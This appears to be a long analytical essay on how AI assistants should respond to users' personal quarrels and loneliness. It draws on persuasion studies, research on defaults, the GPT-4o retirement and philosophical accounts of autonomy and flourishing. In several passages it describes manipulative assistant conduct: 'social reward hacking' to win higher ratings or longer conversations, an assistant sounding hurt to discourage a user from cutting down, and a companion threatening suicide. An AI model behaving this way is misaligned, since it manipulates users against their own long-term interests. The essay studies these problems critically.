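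The best evidence on how persuasive AI is comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The current version reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants said how far they agreed with a position on UK policy, had a typed conversation with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then answered again.

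The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than they did. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

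These settings probably overstate how much an assistant influences people when it gives personal advice. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade, and assistants don't have that instruction by default. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of information it could deliver. It made around 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made around 12 and did no better than the debaters. An argument about washing-up involves few such facts. The advantage was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, and the woman knows far more about her flatmate than most people know about UK policy.

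Other differences suggest that personal advice could have more influence. The participants were paid to talk to a stranger about a position the researchers had assigned. A user who asks about her flatmate wants an answer, may have trusted the assistant for months, and can come back for more advice. She is also the assistant's only source on the quarrel, so it can't easily notice what she has left out. Anthropic mentions UK AI Security Institute research that found people are very likely to follow an AI's guidance, even when the stakes are high.

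Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. This is more reassuring about politics, where an opinion has to last until an election, than about quarrels, where a woman who is angry for one evening can send a message that her flatmate remembers for years.

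### Agreeing, balancing and challenging

A woman might tell an assistant that her flatmate shouted at her over the washing-up, and ask whether she was right to shout back. The assistant could agree with her by default, give both sides, or challenge her account.

| Default | Likely effect on the user | Likely effect on the flatmate |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Feels supported and surer that she was right | Less likely to get an apology, and nobody considers her side |
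| Stay balanced | Hears another side, but may take the reply as agreement | Gets a hearing, though the assistant has to guess what she would say |
| Challenge | More willing to make peace, but may feel judged or blame herself wrongly | More likely to get an apology, even if she doesn't deserve one |

A balanced reply may not be neutral in effect. Cheng and colleagues left a neutral reply out of their experiments because they had found that people often read such replies as approval. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, they give the example of a user who states her view and asks what to do. An assistant that offers suggestions without questioning her view implicitly accepts it. Similarly, an assistant that suggests three tactful ways to word a complaint to the flatmate implicitly accepts that a complaint is warranted.

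Challenging a user's account of a conflict can also do harm. Someone whose partner humiliates her may already half believe that she deserves it, and an assistant that always asks her to consider his point of view would be helping him. Agreeing with her complaints would serve her much better. But an unreasonable person may describe a quarrel in exactly the same words as a mistreated one, so no single default suits both.

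The neutrality discussed so far mostly concerns the user and, like Sharma and colleagues' standard, leaves out the flatmate. A lawyer similarly takes the client's side and leaves the opponent to find her own lawyer. A mediator has duties to both parties and hears from both. The assistant hears from only one person, as a lawyer does, but its users often want a mediator's impartial opinion.

An assistant can consider the flatmate's interests without becoming less neutral. Nobody needs a theory of friendship to think that people shouldn't be condemned unheard. "I've only heard your side" is also accurate. So there are good neutral reasons for an assistant to withhold its verdict on the absent person and mention what she might say. It can be blunter when the user's own account is enough to judge by. If the woman says she read her flatmate's letters, the assistant can tell her that this was wrong,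 just as it can refuse to help a husband read his wife's messages.

Urging her to apologise goes further. Some people think the calmer person should apologise first to keep the peace, while others think a false apology is worse than tension at home. An assistant that recommends either has taken a view on how people should live together.

The flatmate may also be asking an assistant about the row. If they then write to each other, the apology rates from the imagined dilemmas suggest that neither would apologise or admit fault in about 6% of quarrels where both had read criticism, and in 25% where both had read support. This assumes that they decide independently and that people in a real row behave like people imagining one. It also assumes that both have something to apologise for, which neither assistant can know.

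## Can the user's own judgement replace the designer's?

Each flatmate could tell her assistant how to respond when she talks about a quarrel. One might ask for blunt criticism and the other for sympathy, and the company would not have to decide what either needs. This is an attractive way to handle disagreement about good relationships, because a user usually knows better than a designer what kind of life she wants.

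A company can defer to its users by doing what they ask at the moment, which is fairly easy, by letting them set the assistant's manner in advance, or by trying to follow what they would endorse after thinking the matter over with adequate information. The last is the hardest, mainly because most users haven't done that thinking yet.

### Doing what the user asks

A widow who writes "Keep me company for an hour" knows how her day has gone, who she has already phoned and whether she can face phoning anyone else. The assistant has none of this information. If it does as she asks and she dislikes the result, she can say so straight away. The company that designs the assistant treats her as an adult by leaving the judgement to her, and it doesn't need a theory of friendship to do so.

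This seems right, but it works only when the user has asked for something. If the widow writes only "Hello" the next evening, the assistant has to decide whether yesterday's request still stands. If it does, something she said on one bad evening has become her default. If it doesn't, she has to ask for company again every night, which she may find humiliating.

The assistant's earlier replies also affect what people ask for. An assistant that ends with "Do you want to tell me more?" will get more requests to continue, so a company that follows requests is partly following its own default. Following requests also always gives priority to the most recent one. The user who stays up until two in the morning asks for each further reply without ever asking to lose a night's sleep. A company that gives her each reply is assuming that what she wants now matters more than what she wanted earlier in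 the evening.

### Choosing the manner in advance

Settings let people decide at a calmer moment. The mid-2026 version of OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* lists a default style and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Users can also ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and formatting. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates these controls to December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, turning down the warmth makes the tone of replies more emotionally neutral without changing their length or completeness. Users can also write their own instructions.

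People want such different things from an assistant that any single manner will be wrong for many of them. With settings, a widow who wants warmth can have it, and a programmer who finds it grating can turn it down, without either choice affecting the other person.

But users who pick a style from a menu are choosing among options that somebody else designed. OpenAI publishes sample replies, in each of seven styles, to a user who says that somebody read their message an hour ago and asks whether they are overthinking it. The Efficient reply is "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly one says that overthinking isn't "a moral failing", and the Professional one offers to look over the message. None of them treats the silence as a cause for concern or asks who the other person is, although an hour's silence from a husband driving home through a storm is more worrying than the same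 silence from a colleague.

The styles change the tone of ChatGPT's opinion much more than its content. OpenAI calls the default style "clear and neutral", but its sample reply tells the user that people's theories about why someone hasn't answered are usually unhelpful. A user whose partner has promised to answer promptly might want to hear that she is entitled to mind the silence. Users also can't use the settings to override OpenAI's rule on real-world ties.

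### How many people change a default

Settings replace the designer's judgement only for people who use them. Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* reports their average effect as 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, and explains that people choose an option about 27% more when it is preselected. (This appears to mean percentage points, since an effect of 0.68 is roughly the difference between 63% and 37% if opinion is otherwise evenly split.) Effects varied a good deal between studies, and were larger when people took the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. Users could easily see an assistant's usual manner as both.

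*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an experiment on organ donation that included a group with no default. When the form preselected donation, 82% of participants chose to donate, and when it preselected refusal, 42% did. Among those who had to choose for themselves, 79% chose to donate. So most people seem to have been willing, and the refusal default held many of them back. The paper adds that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects from defaults than the early studies did.

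These are mostly single decisions, whereas a user meets the assistant's manner in every reply. She gets more reminders to change it than an employee gets about his pension, but she also has time to get used to it. In the month-long trial of relationship-seeking assistants, people came to like the cold versions more than they had at first. A user who would have made the assistant warmer in her first week may see no reason to by her fourth.

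### Making everybody choose

A company could ask every new user to choose the assistant's manner before the first conversation. In *Active Choosing or Default Rules* (2014), Sunstein sees why active choosing appeals to people who want to avoid paternalism, and he thinks it works well when people understand the matter and their situations differ. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), he adds that choosing helps people learn and develop their preferences and values. A new user asked how warm an assistant should be may think about the question for the first time.

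Sunstein's main objection is that some people would rather not choose. A company that makes them choose for their own good overrides that preference, which is itself paternalistic. He also warns that when a subject is complex and unfamiliar, choosing takes effort and people make serious mistakes.

New users can judge a sample reply, but they often can't judge what six months with a warm assistant will be like. Somebody also has to word the question that asks users what they prefer, and "Friendly or professional?" will get different answers from "Companion or tool?"

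A milder version would let people answer "whatever you think best", but the designer would still need a default for those who did. The designer could instead predict each person's preference from past behaviour. Sunstein's *Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* compares this approach with asking people and with giving everyone the same default. Personalised defaults suit a varied population and save everyone the trouble of choosing. But in surveys about shopping, Sunstein found that most people would rather choose for themselves than have a seller predict what they want. An assistant's designer would also have to decide which behaviour to predict from. If the designer used the length of conversations, the assistant's defaults would again reward engagement, this time separately for each user.

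### The people who chose GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT, after a launch demonstration in which the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that OpenAI then brought the model back for paying subscribers.

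Choosing GPT-4o didn't guarantee that a user would get it. In September, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model during a conversation on sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, and did so on 13 February. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business and education customers could keep using it inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

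The users who were attached to the model had a serious argument. They were adults, many had used it for over a year, and they knew what they were getting. They reasoned that a company that respects people's choices about how to live should also respect their choice of model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes one user who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to". Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user describes crying all morning and asks to be able to choose the earlier model again.

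Some GPT-4o users would not accept another model in its place. One wrote about a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own versions as the model's retirement approached.

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Lai reads this as a sign that losing the choice turned private complaints into a protest about rights. The data fit that reading, but people who write that a company "forced" something on them were already likely to write about rights.

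Wu's larger collection covers 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights. A language model assigned these labels, and checks on its accuracy are at an early stage. Both collections include only people who posted under the hashtag, and Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, so the collections are good evidence of what attached users argued but poor evidence of how many people agreed.

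OpenAI (2026) gave practical reasons for the retirement. It had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. Since then it had improved the personality of its newer models and added the controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models that most people use. (If that figure covers all users, it includes people on the free plan, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is also a great many people.)

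None of these reasons depends on attachment to a model being bad, so the retirement, as OpenAI explained it, passes the test of justification. But the company had earlier listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Outsiders can't tell whether that view influenced the decision to retire GPT-4o.

The users' claim to have chosen GPT-4o became stronger over time. In August 2025, many of them were defending a model that OpenAI had picked for them. After OpenAI brought it back, only people who paid and selected it could use it, so those who remained had plainly chosen it. But by then they were already attached to it, partly because of the model's own manner. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If companies always gave way to such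 protests, the models best at making people attached would last longest. But people also fight to save libraries and pubs they have grown fond of, and few would take that fondness as evidence of faulty judgement.

Even a free and informed choice of GPT-4o wouldn't obviously oblige OpenAI to keep running it. A café's regulars can't make the owner keep it open either, but they can move to another café together. The user who lost Rui could take a transcript elsewhere, but not the model. OpenAI still decides what users can choose from. According to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, the company announced in November 2026 that it would end two older voice modes on 11 December because nearly all voice users had moved to the newest one.

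### What people would endorse on reflection

People can regret both their requests and their settings, so a company might try to follow their considered judgement instead. "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), by Harry Frankfurt, gives the best-known philosophical account of what makes a desire a person's own. Frankfurt distinguishes wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want. He describes two addicts who both take a drug. One hates his craving and wishes he could resist it, while the other is glad of it and would try to bring it back if it faded. Only the willing addict identifies with the desire he acts on.

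Frankfurt wrote about free will, and other philosophers have used his idea to explain autonomy, or governing one's own life. For an assistant, the relevant question would be whether a user who wants to talk to it every night is glad to want this. The answer distinguishes compulsive use from contented use without assuming that machines are poor company.

Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who defended neutrality) developed a related account in the 1970s and 1980s. He came to define autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or try to change them in light of one's values. He also required what he called procedural independence, meaning that nobody has undermined the person's reflection by hypnosis, manipulation or similar influences. A man who decides to obey his priest can be autonomous in this sense, even though the classifier in the disempowerment study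 might flag his request for a ruling.

Some users won't have reflected, so a company that wants to apply either account must predict what they would think if they did, and decide what they would need to know. A user might change her mind about nightly conversations with an assistant if she learned that a month of them made no measurable difference to the average person's loneliness, that the company profits when she renews her subscription, or that her sister misses her. A designer who counts the sister's feelings but not the average loneliness score as relevant already has some idea of what friendship is for.

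### January and June

Suppose a woman who lives alone starts using an assistant for recipes. In January a friend asks whether she can imagine confiding in it every night. She thinks it over and says no, because she would rather have people round. By June she talks to it for an hour each evening. When her friend asks again, she thinks it over just as carefully and says the conversation is one of the best parts of her day.

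Her new opinion could have come about in several ways, and her words in June could be the same in every case. She may have tried such conversations and found that she had been wrong about them. Her friends may have stopped ringing, and she may have decided that she never liked them much. Or the company may have trained the assistant to bring people back, and it may have sounded hurt whenever she mentioned cutting down.

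| Standard | Which judgement counts |
|---|---|
| What she asks for now | June's, because it is June |
| Frankfurt | June's, if she identifies with her desire to talk to the assistant |
| Gerald Dworkin | June's, unless somebody undermined her ability to reflect |
| Sunstein | Either may count, so her welfare or other people's informed choices have to help decide |
| Sugden | Neither is her one true preference |
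| Elster | June's if she learned from experience, but not if she was making the best of losing her friends |
| Nussbaum | Neither settles it, because it also matters whether human company is still open to her |

Frankfurt held that if people identify with their desires, it doesn't matter how they came to have them. He would accept her judgement in June even if the assistant had deliberately cultivated it, a conclusion many critics find hard to accept. Dworkin's condition avoids this result if the assistant manipulated her. But it requires distinguishing influences that spoil reflection from those that inform it, and people with different ideas of friendship will sometimes disagree about which are which. John Christman suggests asking whether she would object to the way her desire developed if she knew about it. A company could test this by telling her how it trained the assistant and seeing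 whether she still feels the same.

### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's test for a nudge is whether it makes people better off, "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) asks whether that means their judgement before or after the nudge. Often the two judgements agree. A man with heart disease who forgets his pills wants reminders beforehand and is glad of them afterwards. A student who wishes she drank less welcomes help. If the woman with the assistant said in June that she wished she could stop, her case would be as easy as the student's.

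Sunstein's harder cases involve people whose preferences come from the nudge itself. Mary likes a cheap health insurance plan if she starts with it, but she would like a generous plan just as much if she started with that one. The woman could likewise come to like whichever of two defaults she was given.

| Default since January | Her judgement in January | Her judgement in June |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, and invites more talk | Against nightly conversations | Glad that she has them |
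| Reserved, and lets talk end | Against nightly conversations | Glad that she never started |

In June she approves of whichever default she has had. A designer could therefore insist on a default that she approves of at both times, which here means the reserved one. But this rule favours whatever people happen to believe before they try something. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences, such as having a child, change people so much that they can't judge those experiences properly in advance. A couple who never wanted children may be delighted with the one they have, and few people would call their delight less genuine than their earlier reluctance.

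Sunstein accepts that his test allows more than one answer in such cases, though it rules out defaults that people dislike afterwards. To choose among the rest, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people select when they have to choose for themselves. Welfare gives little basis for choosing between the warm and cold versions in the month-long trial, since both had much the same effect on it.

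Informed choices would be more useful. A company could ask volunteers to try each manner for three months and then pick one. If 60 out of 100 picked the reserved manner, that would be a decent reason to start new users on it, but it wouldn't show which manner this woman would pick. The volunteers might also favour whichever manner they had tried last.

### Whether there is a settled preference to find

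The economist Robert Sugden argues in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (2017) that this approach wrongly assumes each person has a stable inner preference, hidden by errors and lack of information, that a designer could recover. He calls this idea "psychologically ungrounded". On his account, what people prefer often depends on how they look at the options, and a nudge changes how they look at them.

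He illustrates this with Sunstein's example of a patient called Thomas. A doctor who stresses the benefits of an operation can persuade Thomas to have it, and Thomas will then judge that he chose well. But he may wish he had refused if, shortly before the operation, he reads a website that stresses the risks. Nothing about Thomas determines which of these is his real judgement.

The woman's judgement in June may be just as changeable. She may be glad to have the assistant at eleven at night and embarrassed by it at her brother's barbecue on Sunday. If a designer goes by what she says at night because she is relaxed, or by what she says on Sunday because she is among people, the designer has chosen for her. This objection seems strong against any company that claims to know what its users really want. It doesn't show that all judgements are equally good, since some rest on false beliefs.

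Sunstein and Sugden agree that people who want help with self-control should get it, but disagree about how many such people there are. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, 70% said yes. Sugden replies that almost anyone could say yes to that, and that the question's opening words, "Many people believe", are themselves a nudge. He would rather count how many people restrict themselves when they get the chance. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, users locked about 3,000 accounts a week with a "panic button". That is about 0.1% a week, or at most 6% over a year if no account is locked twice.

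An AI company could offer a similar lock on late conversations and count how many people use it. Low numbers wouldn't prove that few people need the lock, because those who need it most may avoid it. But everyone who used it would have asked for the restriction themselves.

### Preferences that adapt

In one version of the woman's story, she comes to disdain her friends after losing them. Jon Elster analysed such changes of mind in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it shifts, without the person noticing, to fit what she can get. He distinguished this from deliberately learning to want less, and from changing one's mind through experience.

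One sign that a preference is adaptive, or sour grapes, is that it reverses once the missing option becomes available. If the woman's friends start inviting her again and she happily drops the nightly conversations with the assistant, her judgement in June was probably adaptive. If she goes to their dinners and still looks forward to talking to it afterwards, she has more likely learned something about herself. The test is fairly neutral because it applies equally to a man who sneers at assistants because he can't afford one. However, it only works if the friends come back, which the company can't arrange.

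Martha Nussbaum goes further in *Women and Human Development* (2000), where she describes Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln who accepted being paid less than the men as the way things were. Nussbaum argues that such acceptance doesn't prove the arrangement is fair. She judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be, and her list of central capabilities includes being able to live with other people and care for them. Someone who chooses solitude but could have company still has this capability.

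Nussbaum would therefore want to know whether the woman still has friends she could ring, the time to see them and the confidence to try. If she does, her contentment in June deserves respect, but if she doesn't, she has lost something important, even if she doesn't mind. This seems to describe the worry about dependence better than counting hours does, but it openly relies on a view of the good in which a decent life includes being able to have human company. Nussbaum thinks that people of many religions and philosophies could accept her list for political purposes. Even so, it would be insulting to tell the bedridden woman who has outlived her friends that her pleasure in an assistant is only an adaptation.

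Philosophers who defend relational accounts of autonomy object to treating the woman's judgement as something she forms alone, because they argue that people learn to judge for themselves through their relationships with others, and that some relationships take this ability away. An assistant could have either effect. A woman whose family belittles her may start to trust her own opinions because an assistant takes them seriously, while another may stop testing her opinions because the assistant always agrees with her.

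Within this group, Andrea Westlund holds that an autonomous person is ready to answer for her commitments when somebody questions them. The woman in June would pass Westlund's test if she could take her friend's doubts seriously and reply to them, whatever she decided. Marina Oshana looks instead at people's actual circumstances, and holds that someone who lives under another's control isn't autonomous, however willingly she accepts it. GPT-4o's users might fail Oshana's test even if they all endorsed the relationship on reflection, because OpenAI could end it with two weeks' notice. That would be a demanding standard for a user's friendship with a machine, though, since hardly anyone controls whether a human friend moves away.

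### When the assistant changes the judge

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) applies these problems to AI. Developers usually treat a user's goals as fixed and train the assistant to serve them. But when a user feels that she is in a relationship with an assistant, what she wants and how she rates what she gets may both change. Kirk and colleagues use "socioaffective alignment" to mean making an assistant serve people's goals while taking account of this mutual influence.

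They warn of "social reward hacking", in which an assistant uses social cues to shape people's preferences so that it gets higher ratings or longer conversations at the expense of their long-term well-being. This can happen without the user or the company intending it. If an assistant is scored on whether users say they are glad of it, it can raise its score by helping them more or by making them easier to please. In the woman's case, both would produce the same good rating in June.

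Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas. An assistant may have to choose between what a user wants now and what would benefit her later. Its influence makes it harder to tell which of her choices are still her own. The value of its company may conflict with her need for other people. To help resolve these dilemmas, they draw on a psychological theory that everyone needs competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging and connection). They suggest, for example, that an assistant might make some tasks slightly harder so that people don't lose their skills, and they want systems that help users notice patterns they wouldn't endorse if they were aware of them.

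The three needs are broad enough for most people to accept, but people rank them differently. A monk may value belonging to his community far above autonomy. "Relatedness" also leaves open whether an assistant's company can satisfy the need. Kirk and colleagues think it may in some ways, but still ask how to balance such company against "authentic human connection". The theory of needs may have evidence behind it, but the word "authentic" adds a judgement about which kind of connection is better.

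### What the designer still decides

Following users' requests requires the fewest assumptions about what is good. The company assumes that a user's present wish should normally prevail, and has to decide for itself only when the user hasn't expressed one. That is a small assumption about any single reply. But small talk, pauses and goodbyes make up much of an evening's conversation, and users seldom give instructions about them, so the company has to decide how the assistant handles them.

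The designer decides which settings to offer, how to describe them and what users get if they never open them. Users can at least see these decisions and complain about them. A control for how often the assistant mentions other people would let users override much more of the company's view of good relationships than a control for emojis does.

Reflective endorsement gives the designer the most discretion of the three if the company predicts what users would endorse, even though it sounds the most respectful. The designer then chooses which facts matter, which influences distort a judgement, and whether the user's judgement in January or in June counts. A designer who dislikes machine companionship could defend almost any restriction by saying that users would endorse it if they thought about it more carefully.

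The company can give up much of that discretion by asking people to reflect instead of doing it for them. It could keep the woman's answer from January, show it to her in June, explain how it trained the assistant, and let her decide whether to change anything. If she still wants her nightly conversations, Frankfurt would be satisfied, and Dworkin probably would be too. Nussbaum would still want to know about her friends. The designer would also have to decide how often to ask someone who seems content, and the woman could fairly object that married people aren't asked every six months whether they still endorse their marriage.

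## If some view is unavoidable, how much of one should be built in, and who should decide?

Even a company that often asks its users what they want has to decide how its assistant answers a new user's "Hello", or a remark about a sister in the middle of a job application. It can build in only enough of a view to rule out relationships that almost anyone would condemn, or it can start from a fuller idea of a good life and train the assistant to help people towards it. Researchers have defended both approaches, and both groups have had to answer the charge that they are telling people how to live.

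### Ruling out bad relationships

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) take the more modest course in *The Code That Binds Us*. They look for a minimal set of requirements that no relationship with an assistant should violate, and count any relationship that meets them as appropriate. Beyond that, they leave each person to decide what kind of relationship with AI, if any, they want. The same six researchers wrote the chapter on relationships in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, where Gabriel and colleagues justify this restraint on the grounds that users may reasonably disagree about what a good relationship with an assistant would be.

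The requirements rest on benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care, four values that the researchers find in good relationships between people. A relationship needn't always benefit people, but there is a presumption against one that never does, or whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. Flourishing means having room for personal growth, so that people can become who they want to be and live well with others. Autonomy means acting on one's own motives. The researchers connect it with consent, which people can give only if they are capable of deciding, know the relevant facts and aren't under anyone's control. Care means a commitment to meeting people's needs without abusing the power that comes with looking after them.

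The researchers draw practical advice from these values. Developers shouldn't try to create emotional dependence, for instance by having the assistant say it missed the user. They could learn from therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance. Agreeing to the terms of service on the first day may not be enough, because few people can foresee how an assistant will shape their preferences.

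Gabriel and colleagues argue that developers also have duties to people who depend on an assistant for practical reasons, perhaps more extensive duties than private companies usually accept. In their example, a visually impaired man might not register for a programme that helps people get around the city, because his assistant already does this for him. If the company then withdraws the assistant, he is left with neither. Such duties are demanding for a minimal theory, but they don't assume that one way of living is better than another.

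### How thin are the four values?

Each value appears in the two works in two versions, one that nearly everyone could accept and one that depends on a fuller view of what makes a relationship good.

| Value | Thinner version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | An assistant shouldn't leave its user consistently worse off | Life without deep ties to other people is less meaningful |
| Flourishing | It shouldn't stop people from becoming who they want to be | People develop by dealing with others who resist their wishes |
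| Autonomy | It shouldn't coerce or deceive | People should act on motives of their own |
| Care | A company shouldn't exploit those who depend on its product | Whoever gives care should be attentive and emotionally responsive |

The thinner versions are enough to rule out a companion that threatens suicide when the user wants to leave.

Flourishing is the least thin of the four. Manzini and colleagues worry about "frictionless" relationships, in which the assistant never disagrees or makes demands. They quote a Replika user who likes that a robot has no family, children or friends to deal with. They fear that people who get used to this will expect the same ease from other people, or withdraw from them. They may be right, but this matters only if dealing with difficult people is worth the trouble, and someone who is tired of it after forty years could reasonably think it isn't.

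The researchers partly anticipate this objection. They don't think everyone should want to use an assistant to improve themselves, and they point out that such a requirement would be hard to defend even between human friends. They complain that if companies build only for immediate satisfaction, people who do want to develop won't have a product that helps them. That version of flourishing is much thinner, because the researchers want the option to exist without prescribing who should take it.

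Autonomy looks like a thin value to most readers in Western countries, but less so elsewhere. A daughter who marries the man her parents picked, because they picked him, may not be acting on a motive of her own in the researchers' sense. Manzini and colleagues hope to leave room for everyone, but they acknowledge that they build on Western traditions and are unlikely to represent other cultures' ideas of appropriateness well.

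Even if the values were as thin as intended, they would leave most defaults undecided. They rule out telling the woman with the job application that she doesn't need her sister, but they permit all four replies to her remark, from the warm one to the brief acknowledgement. None of these is coercive or exploitative, so a company that adopted the minimal theory would still have to choose among them. A theory that gave more guidance would have to build in more of a view.

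### Aiming at flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The researchers, who come from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere and wrote in a personal capacity, compare AI safety with twentieth-century psychology. Psychologists learned a great deal about mental illness but couldn't work out from that alone what a good life is.

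Proponents of positive alignment picture an assistant's possible behaviour as a landscape in which a ball rolls downhill and settles in a valley. Some valleys are failures such as flattery or manipulation, and safety training puts hills around them. The hills keep the ball out but don't send it anywhere in particular, so it may come to rest on a wide plain of behaviour that is merely not unsafe. Positive alignment would add valleys that represent good behaviour. The picture helps distinguish the two aims, but somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as good.

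Such an assistant would remember a user's goals over months or years and could give them priority over passing impulses. It might resist a request that conflicted with a long-term goal the user had stated. It would learn when to disagree, when to defer and when to step back. If a man asked for help with a difficult letter to his brother, it would ideally help in a way that also made him better at writing the next one. Laukkonen and colleagues would judge the assistant partly by whether people gained skill, independence and resilience, which would mean following them over time.

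The proposal depends on what flourishing is, and Laukkonen and colleagues describe four families of theory. The first equates flourishing with happiness, and the second with getting what one wants, including what one wants on reflection. The third lists goods that are valuable whether or not anyone wants them, such as close relationships. The fourth focuses on virtue and the use of human capacities. Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose one, and suggest that the elements support each other, since virtues help people reach goals and reaching goals makes them happy.

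The four theories often agree, but a default matters most when they don't. The bedridden woman may be happiest, and get exactly what she wants, by talking to an assistant all afternoon, yet by a theory that lists close human relationships among the goods, she would be better off spending that time with people. An assistant deciding whether to mention the local volunteer visiting service can't follow all four theories at once.

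Laukkonen and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by distinguishing "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the assistant to help her act on her own deeper goals, from imposition, in which someone else sets the goals. People who just want an assistant that follows instructions should be able to have one. This is a good answer for users who have given that authorisation, but it is less help with a default, which nobody has authorised.

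The researchers also reply that safety training already contains unacknowledged values. Assistants refuse to explain how to build a bomb but may help a farmer run a factory farm more efficiently, even though many people object to factory farming on ethical grounds. This seems right, and it counts against any claim that a minimal theory is neutral. But it doesn't show that a fuller theory is just as acceptable, because far more people agree that bombs are bad than agree on how best to spend an evening.

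Laukkonen and colleagues accept that any call for alignment, including their own, comes from some cultural vantage point, and that many people will find the result anything from slightly wrong to harmful. They would base their assistant on values that at least don't rule out liberty and pluralism, though they concede that some cultures explicitly reject individual agency.

### A mode that people switch on

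Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a more limited proposal in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. They would leave the usual assistant as it is, but they want each company to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply.

Users would choose one of three roles for the assistant. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. When the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch its role. If someone kept asking for reassurance or seemed to be losing sleep, the assistant could slow the conversation, describe the pattern and ask whether they wanted a different role.

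Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who asks again and again about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time the comforting answer is that the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is wrong, but over several weeks they can put off an honest look at the situation. Rating one reply at a time will never catch this, so the researchers suggest three kinds of signal that might:

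- Features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's perspective. These are cheap to score, but researchers would have to check that they predict anything important.
- A second model that predicts how a conversation will eventually turn out from its first part. This costs more, and somebody still has to say what counts as turning out well.
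- Comparing whole conversations by what people say later, so that training favours those that ended in less regret. This is the most direct method and the most expensive, because it means waiting weeks for the answers.

How much people regret a choice depends partly on how others treat them for making it, so regret is a less neutral measure than it seems, even though it comes from the user. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to marry a man her parents dislike. The invented figures show how many women in her position regret each choice two years later.

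| | Regret marrying him | Regret giving him up |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who would cut her off | 50% | 30% |
| Parents who would come round | 15% | 30% |

An assistant trained to minimise regret would steer her away from the marriage in the first family and towards it in the second. That may be prudent advice, but it also reinforces the parents' threat. The more harshly families punished disobedience, the more the assistant would recommend obedience. A company could exclude regret caused by other people's pressure, but it would then have to decide which pressure is legitimate.

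Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism with choice, transparency and the freedom to switch back. They concede that an opt-in doesn't fully solve the problem, since labels and framing still steer people, and they want outsiders to audit both. "Coach" is an appealing label, for example, and "Challenge me" would probably attract different people. Their comparison of the assistant to a parent who won't give a child all the sweets it asks for is a little unfortunate, because that is a textbook case of paternalism, though they also mention therapists and mentors, whom adults choose.

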